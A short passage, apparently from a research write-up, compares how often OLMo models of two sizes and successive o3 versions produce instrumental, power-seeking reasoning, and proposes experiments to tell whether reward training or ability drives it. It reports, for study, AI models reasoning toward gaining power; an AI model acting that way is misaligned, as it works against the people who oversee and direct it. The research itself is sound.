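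OLMo offers the closest thing to a clean comparison, because its developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model using the same methods as the smaller one. The larger model gave more answers with instrumental reasoning both before reinforcement learning (27 of 76, compared with 19) and after it (17, compared with 9). Coupling predicts this pattern, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one after reinforcement learning about one time in ten.

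The o3 versions all began as the same model, but the later ones had both more ability and more practice at earning rewards, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. To do that, researchers could train copies of one model to the same level of ability with different scoring rules, and train models of several sizes with the same rules. If power-seeking varied with the rules but not with size, training would be a more likely cause than ability.
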